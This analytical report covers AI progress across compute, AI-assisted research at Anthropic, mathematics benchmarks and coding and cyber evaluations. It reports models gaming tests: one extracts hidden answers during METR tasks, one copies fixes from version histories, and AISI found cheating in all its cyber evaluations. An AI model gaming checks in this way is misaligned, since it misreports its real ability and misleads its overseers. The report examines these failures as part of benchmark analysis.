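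Larger training runs do not seem to explain the early rise. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-4 and that Anthropic used about 2.7 × 10^25 for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thus used about 30% more compute than GPT-4, but its horizon was more than three times as long. Both estimates are rough, and GPT-4's true figure could be double the estimate or less than half of it. Even so, better data and training methods, possibly including more reinforcement learning, are more likely causes than larger training runs. Laboratories have published too little about these models to be sure.

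Competition may also have contributed. No model in Epoch AI's table scored higher than GPT-4 for almost a year after its release. From February 2024, the record moved back and forth among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Because the record is the best score from any company, it tends to rise faster when more companies are close to the top, even if none of them is improving faster than before.

The evidence best fits a picture in which progress among non-reasoning models sped up in the first half of 2024 and reasoning training added a jump a few months later. It is less clear whether reasoning training also permanently increased the rate of progress.

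### AI that speeds up AI research

Since late 2025, AI systems have done much of the work of developing new ones, which may also have sped up progress. This can't explain the faster progress that began in 2024. In an Alignment Forum comment, popst argues that AI did not speed up researchers until they had models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, at least 18 months after the ECI began rising faster. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic was fairly confident in its August 2026 risk report that its own speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI assistance, although it considered AI a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

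The most detailed evidence for 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 staff. The blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

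The comparison period starts in March 2024, so it includes the first year of reasoning models. Any doubling since then is in addition to the earlier acceleration.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, had given lower figures. thezvi reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

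The speedup measured from Epoch AI's public scores can depend heavily on one or two models. Anthropic's best ECI score rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. It then rose about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released only 12 days before Fable 5, the ratio falls to 1.3.

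Growth in the record score across all companies sped up less, if at all. The record rose about 15 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5, close to the longer trend of 14. Anthropic's best model was more than 3 points behind OpenAI's at the start of October 2025, and Anthropic held the record by June 2026, so part of its faster progress was catching up.

Revenue, which doesn't depend on benchmarks, shows a similar effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. As Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, the combined growth rate rises towards 10 times a year, even if neither company grows faster than before.

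METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae describes that figure as very uncertain. METR thinks other causes also mattered a great deal in late 2025. People still direct the research and mostly use the models as assistants.

Surveys of staff are poor evidence for the size of the effect. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR gave these answers little weight. Even if they were accurate, progress would not be 12 times as fast. If running experiments takes half the time of a research project and AI makes all the other work 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. In a review from May, METR (2026) had already criticised a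 staff survey that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report, partly for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

Counts of code are more objective but also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as before and that the models do not write longer programs for the same purpose. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

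METR says its estimate may be too high because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, where progress may be faster than elsewhere, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said full details could help other companies speed up too. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according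 to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's researchers disagreed with one another about some of the findings.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, provided that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase and that even greater acceleration seems likely. Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

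The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that the model has not met the threshold, but that this assessment is uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic said that the company has met it. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models, not what it has observed in current ones, so the filing adds a forecast to METR's estimate but no new measurement.

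## Mathematics, from contest problems to open problems

Mathematics has the clearest record of rapid gains. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school problems still challenged AI systems in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 the systems were solving problems written for top human experts. In 2026, they began to settle questions that had been open for decades.

### Contests and who marked them

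o1's jump from 12% to 74% on the 2024 AIME left little room for improvement. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-5.2 on the 2025 contest. The company ran that test itself, and the questions had been public for ten months. A perfect score mainly shows that the AIME no longer separates strong models.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder. Contestants write full proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its own. OpenAI also published its proofs, so others could check them. A user on the Lean community's forum (2025) noted that OpenAI's model had about as much time as the students and used no tools, but that it was unclear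 how much compute it used in that time.

First Proof, a 2026 project by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from its contributors' unpublished work. OpenAI ran an internal model on the first ten problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees, who did not know which system had written which proof (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that passed.

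### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath

FrontierMath avoids the need for referees by asking for answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems.

| Date | Score on Tier 4 | Version |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% (best at launch) | Original |
| October 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | Original |
| May 2026 | 48% | Original |
| September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Corrected, 43 problems |

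The last two rows are not strictly comparable. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to a version history on systems-analysis.ru. Across all of FrontierMath, it changed or removed 147 of 350 problems. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had wrong official answers, solving every problem correctly would have earned only about 62% on the original set, and the 48% from May would have been more than three quarters of that maximum. Some of the errors were probably less serious, but part of the jump to 97.6% must come from the corrections and removals.

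OpenAI also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Even if all seven removed problems came from those 20, 13 remained. GPT-6 Astra missed only about one problem in the whole corrected set, so unless the arrangement has changed, it must have solved nearly all the problems Epoch AI held back.

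Single runs can be misleading on such a small set. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight different problems overall, so it solved only four both times.

### Informal arguments and formal proofs

The gold-medal systems of 2025 worked in ordinary language. They wrote long chains of thought, tried several approaches and checked their own drafts for mistakes. More compute allows more drafts and checking, but a model that misses a gap when writing a proof may miss it again when checking.

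Writing the proof in Lean removes that weakness, because Lean's kernel, a small and heavily scrutinised program, does the checking instead of the model. But it takes extra work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 in 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The 18-page proof cites a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain, so the Lean version had to include a proof of that theorem from first principles.

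Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted the 2024 Olympiad problems in Lean, after people had translated them. A language model proposed possible next steps, Lean applied them and returned whatever was left to prove, and a search modelled on AlphaZero's followed the most promising lines. AlphaProof had already trained on millions of formal problems, learning from each proof it found. On the hardest Olympiad problems, it also trained while it worked. It generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more specific versions, and used reinforcement learning on them until it could prove the original. This makes it hard to separate training compute from inference compute, because the model's parameters change while it is answering.

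AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold, though some of the solutions took days. A year later, the informal systems did better within the students' time limit. Contest problems therefore don't require formal search, and companies now use Lean largely to check proofs that a model has found informally. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

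### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Announcements like these are a poor guide to what inference spending achieves, because companies seldom disclose their failures or costs. FrontierMath Erdős reports both. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

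Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It must prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. It can use algebra and programming software but has no internet access. A separate program checks that the model has proved the exact statement Epoch AI supplied, without adding assumptions or changing definitions.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 per attempt, GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost about $10,000 each, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem. Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets or different software, and solved three more.

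| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best previous construction, the largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as one likes if n is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

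### What the extra money bought

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run, and solved 2.5 times as many problems. The average cost per solved problem therefore rose from about $10,000 to $44,000. Returns seem to fall steeply, but Epoch AI did not design the extra attempts to measure returns. Those attempts varied in budget and software, and they included eight further solutions to problems 74 and 126, which did not increase the number of problems solved.

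A mistaken price assumption allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the benchmark run at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the intended $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. Epoch AI therefore excluded the solution to problem 1, which had cost $405. The run produced two solutions within $300 and three within about $550. One extra solution is too little to estimate a trend, and the model might have planned its work differently if it had known its true budget.

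The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of all spending, and the cheapest success on each of the five problems adds up to less than $1,600. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 other problems. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten other results and said that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Such a figure can make solving open problems look far cheaper than it is if it leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

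Repeated attempts can help with problems like 548 and 571, which GPT-6 Astra solved once in three tries. A problem that the model has a one-in-three chance of solving would go unsolved in three attempts about 30% of the time, so the model may be able to solve a few of the unsolved problems with more attempts. With a 10% chance, a problem would go unsolved 73% of the time. The results cannot distinguish such problems from those the model would never solve.

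GPT-6 Astra may also have found arguments that it couldn't formalise within the budget, in which case the benchmark understates its mathematical ability.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from published proofs by a newer, unreleased OpenAI model. An 11-fold increase in spending on GPT-6 Astra had earlier added only three. The better model probably mattered more than the extra money, although OpenAI was not bound by Epoch AI's limits and has not published what its failed attempts cost.

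### The 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The Navier–Stokes solution, however, took a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to $100 to $1,000 per result.

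On these figures, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 groups, or about 6% of the problems posed. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each published group cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. The upper end is close to Epoch AI's $10,000 figure, but the two sets of problems may differ greatly in difficulty.

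The best-checked major result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all of these real parts equal 1/2. The new proof excludes any zeros with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, any below 1/8. Earlier work had excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edges of the range. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check, and Leech and colleagues see little room for error in the formal statement because it is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. OpenAI did not obtain this result by its usual procedure, so the three-hour average does not apply.

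Other results are less secure. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three linked manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions. The claimed answer depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release.

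Only 42% of the main results came with complete Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results with no Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In late November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals, but added that OpenAI had corrected other papers whose errors invalidated their conclusions. Checking is slow partly because some of the papers are barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems.

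OpenAI has since made larger claims. On 26 October, it said its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. It said they had also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is about waves. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи* (2026), the models formalised each result in Lean the day after finding it, but independent review is still to come. OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Outsiders cannot assess that claim because the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it.

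### Known ideas and faulty statements

Some results earlier claimed as new mathematics had already been published. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The 68 conjectures reduce this risk because no one knew of a solution when Bloom chose them, and all the models Epoch AI had evaluated by late October were trained only on data from before the first solutions.

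A model may still have learned the main ideas for a proof, even if it had not learned the proof itself. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. By contrast, Quanta Magazine reported that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks and used related techniques to solve other problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that people also solve open problems by combining known methods, and that experts may need a long time to decide how much of a proof is new. Borrowed ideas weaken claims about originality more than claims about the speed of progress, since the problems were still open when the models solved them.

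Faulty questions are a problem even for formal proof, because Lean checks the statement it is given, which may not be the one the mathematician meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier search through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and their variants. The search settled nine statements from seven problems but clearly resolved only four of those problems. One question used the word "density", which has several meanings. The program disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

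The formal proof and the written paper can also differ. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the company's paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But a reader who wants to learn why the result is true cannot assume that the paper explains what the computer checked.

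### Answering questions and choosing them

All these tests start with a question that someone has already chosen. In much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it, and Erdős was as famous for his problems as for his theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures only the ability to answer questions.

OpenAI's model may also have started to choose questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, posing a new question is much easier than posing one that matters. No program can check whether a question matters,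 so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cannot train a model to pose important questions as directly as it trains one to write proofs.

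## Software and cyber tasks

As in mathematics, a program can check much of the work in software. A software agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, can also run its own code and see what goes wrong before it submits anything, which a model answering a contest problem usually can't do. Cyber tasks provide similar feedback, because an attempt to get into a test system visibly succeeds or fails.

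### Acting, checking and trying again

An agent fixing a bug reads the code, changes it and runs it. Any error message helps it decide what to try next on the same task. Developers can also use the results of such tests as rewards in training.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models' success rates rise when they can submit many answers to the same task. In half of the runs, models were told only that their answer had been saved. In these runs, later submissions raised the success rate on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks from real software projects, by 12.7 percentage points. Scoring only the last submission made no difference, so models generally kept a correct solution once they had one. When the researchers told models whether each answer was correct, the gain was 16.0 points. On Terminal-Bench, whose tasks require a command line, the gains were 8.4 points without this feedback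 and 12.4 with it.

Starting from scratch helped less. The researchers compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together used the same number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. The ten runs solved only 2.8 percentage points more of SWE-bench Pro and 6.3 more of Terminal-Bench, compared with 18.9 more of Humanity's Last Exam. An agent that starts again probably spends many of its tokens rereading files and repeating setup.

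Long runs use a lot of tokens because the model processes everything it has read and written so far each time it acts. If every step adds s tokens, n steps use

s + 2s + … + ns = s × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. Five times as many steps therefore take about 25 times as many tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 50 steps use about 473,000 tokens and 250 steps use about 16 million, or 34 times as many. Their own software limits this growth by replacing earlier text with a summary whenever the text exceeds 130,000 tokens.

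Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had solved each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. This number grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task. Those figures rise much faster than the formula, which allows at most a 60-fold increase from a minute to an hour.

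### What the SWE-bench audits leave standing

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct faults in the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them at the time. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

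To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the problem description did not mention. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used any other name failed.

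If all 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. A record of 80.9% is so close to that ceiling that the slowdown is weak evidence about the models. Some models may also have scored points unfairly. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These account for 6.2 points of its score, slightly more than the total rise over the six months. For one of them, its chain of thought included details from the release notes of the software it was fixing. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory.

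The earlier rise is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's audit implies that o3, released in April 2025, consistently solved the other 362 problems, or 72% of the benchmark, which is more than double GPT-4o's score from eight months before. Memory may have helped o3 as well, but the audit does not show by how much.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that advice a few months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A researcher, working from reviews by AI agents, judged 200 tasks to be broken, while engineers who examined the same suspect tasks counted 249. A separate audit, in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

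These counts give a minimum for how much of the rise must be real. A model that scored 80.3% solved 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, it solved at least 387 of the 531 sound ones, or 73%. A model that scored 23.3% solved 170 tasks, which is at most 32% of the sound ones. The score on sound tasks therefore rose by at least 41 points, or at least 35 points using the engineers' higher count of broken tasks.

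But a model can pass a sound test without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. According to the software company Hyrax (2026), the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor blocked access to the version history and restricted internet use, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Hyrax's account is second-hand, and Cursor sells a competing model. If the figures are right, Opus 4.8 lost only about a sixth of its successes, so it could solve most of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer.

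Part of the rise on SWE-bench Pro very likely also came from larger token budgets and better software around the models. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on 100 of the tasks with up to 30 million tokens each, and the average score was 67%. Two of the six models dated from May and August 2025. Even if the four newer models had each scored 80%, those two would have averaged 42%, far above the first publicly recorded score of 23.3%. The comparison is loose because they allowed repeated submissions and used a subset of the tasks. But the range of tasks that models could solve at all also grew much less from older to newer models on SWE-bench Pro than on Terminal-Bench.

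Coding ability has therefore improved quickly, even if we allow generously for faulty tests and copied answers. But the 57-point rise in eight months is a poor estimate of how fast the models themselves improved.

### One model, three time horizons

METR ran into a similar problem, even though it wrote its own instructions and scoring rules for many of its software tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

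The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts a long task six times, solving it once, failing twice and cheating three times. Its success rate is 17% if the cheating runs count as failures, 33% if they are left out and 67% if they count as successes. METR has few tasks that take people more than eight hours, so a change like this on several of them can move the whole curve.

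METR normally counts cheating as failure, so a model gets no credit for exploiting a badly built test. This is reasonable because a model that merely finds the expected output has not written the working program it was asked for. But GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had worked honestly. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore underestimate what the model can do, even if it accurately describes how often the model did what it was asked.

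Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated avoids that assumption. The estimate is fair if the model would have succeeded as often in those runs as in its honest ones. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is. METR's more immediate problem was that excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

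There is also a case for counting the runs as successes, because the model produced a result that the scoring program accepted, and finding a way round the test can take skill. METR notes that the wording of a task and the prompts in its software can affect how often models cheat, so some runs may reflect unclear rules. The figure has some use as an upper limit on what the model could achieve. However, a shortcut through a task that takes a human 20 hours may take minutes to find, in which case the human time no longer describes the work the model did.

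METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It believes GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of other benchmark results OpenAI shared with it. The lowest figure fits that view best. It puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

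Training on automatic tests could encourage such cheating, which would make it another case of reward hacking. Cheating also occurs outside METR's tasks. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### How fast cyber horizons have grown

AISI measures cyber ability with self-contained security tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take an expert. It calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. To compare models over time, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task.

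In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. These doubling times imply 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth a year, respectively. The faster estimate covers the period since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

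A separate study by the research firm Lyptus also found an acceleration, with an estimated doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Ten security professionals helped set the human completion times for the tasks. The two studies use different tasks and success rates, so the gap between 4.7 and 5.7 months means little.

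Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were well above AISI's 8-month and 4.7-month trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so its time horizon is too long for these tasks to measure. AISI also has few measured human times for those six, since it timed experts on only a little over a third of the full task set and estimated the rest.

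AISI also tests whether models can complete a long operation. Its test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and has 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

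A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference. The newer version also finished AISI's other simulated network in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. Both networks are easier targets than a well-run company because nobody is defending them, there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the models start with access to the network.

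Models that anyone can download are close behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 had seven months earlier. On the shorter tasks, it matched models that were four months older.

### Separating larger budgets from newer models

Every model in AISI's trend had the same 2.5-million-token limit, so larger budgets cannot explain the doubling time of 4.7 months. But recent models could do much more when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens.

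| 80% time horizon on cyber tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | 6 times |
| The best models by mid-2026 | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 7 times |
| Effect of better models | 3 times | 3.5 times | – |

The best models at the large budget had a horizon 21 times as long as the weaker model's at the small budget. Better models account for a factor of only 3 to 3.5, and the larger budget accounts for the rest. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. Giving the best models 20 times as many tokens therefore lengthened their horizon by about as much as a year of new models would have at a fixed budget.

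AISI also found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the others because it is longer than any task in the set. AISI had earlier said that success rates without the small token limit were too high to calculate a horizon.

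AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rises by about the same amount each time the token limit doubles. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The runs were still cheap, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60 with a limit of 50 million tokens. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If a model succeeds in one run out of five, the relevant cost is five times the price of a run. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, calls this the cost per success. It is high when the token budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

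In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, larger token budgets raised scores much less on software tasks than on cyber tasks. Raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, and raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench. On the cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Part of the reason is that developers already test software agents with large budgets. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Broken tasks may also contribute to the early plateau on SWE-bench Pro, because extra work can't reveal a requirement that appears only in the hidden tests.

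AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. Even there, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### From finished tasks to finished products

If agents can do hours of programming for a few dollars, software output should rise. It has, but by much less than the benchmark gains might suggest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

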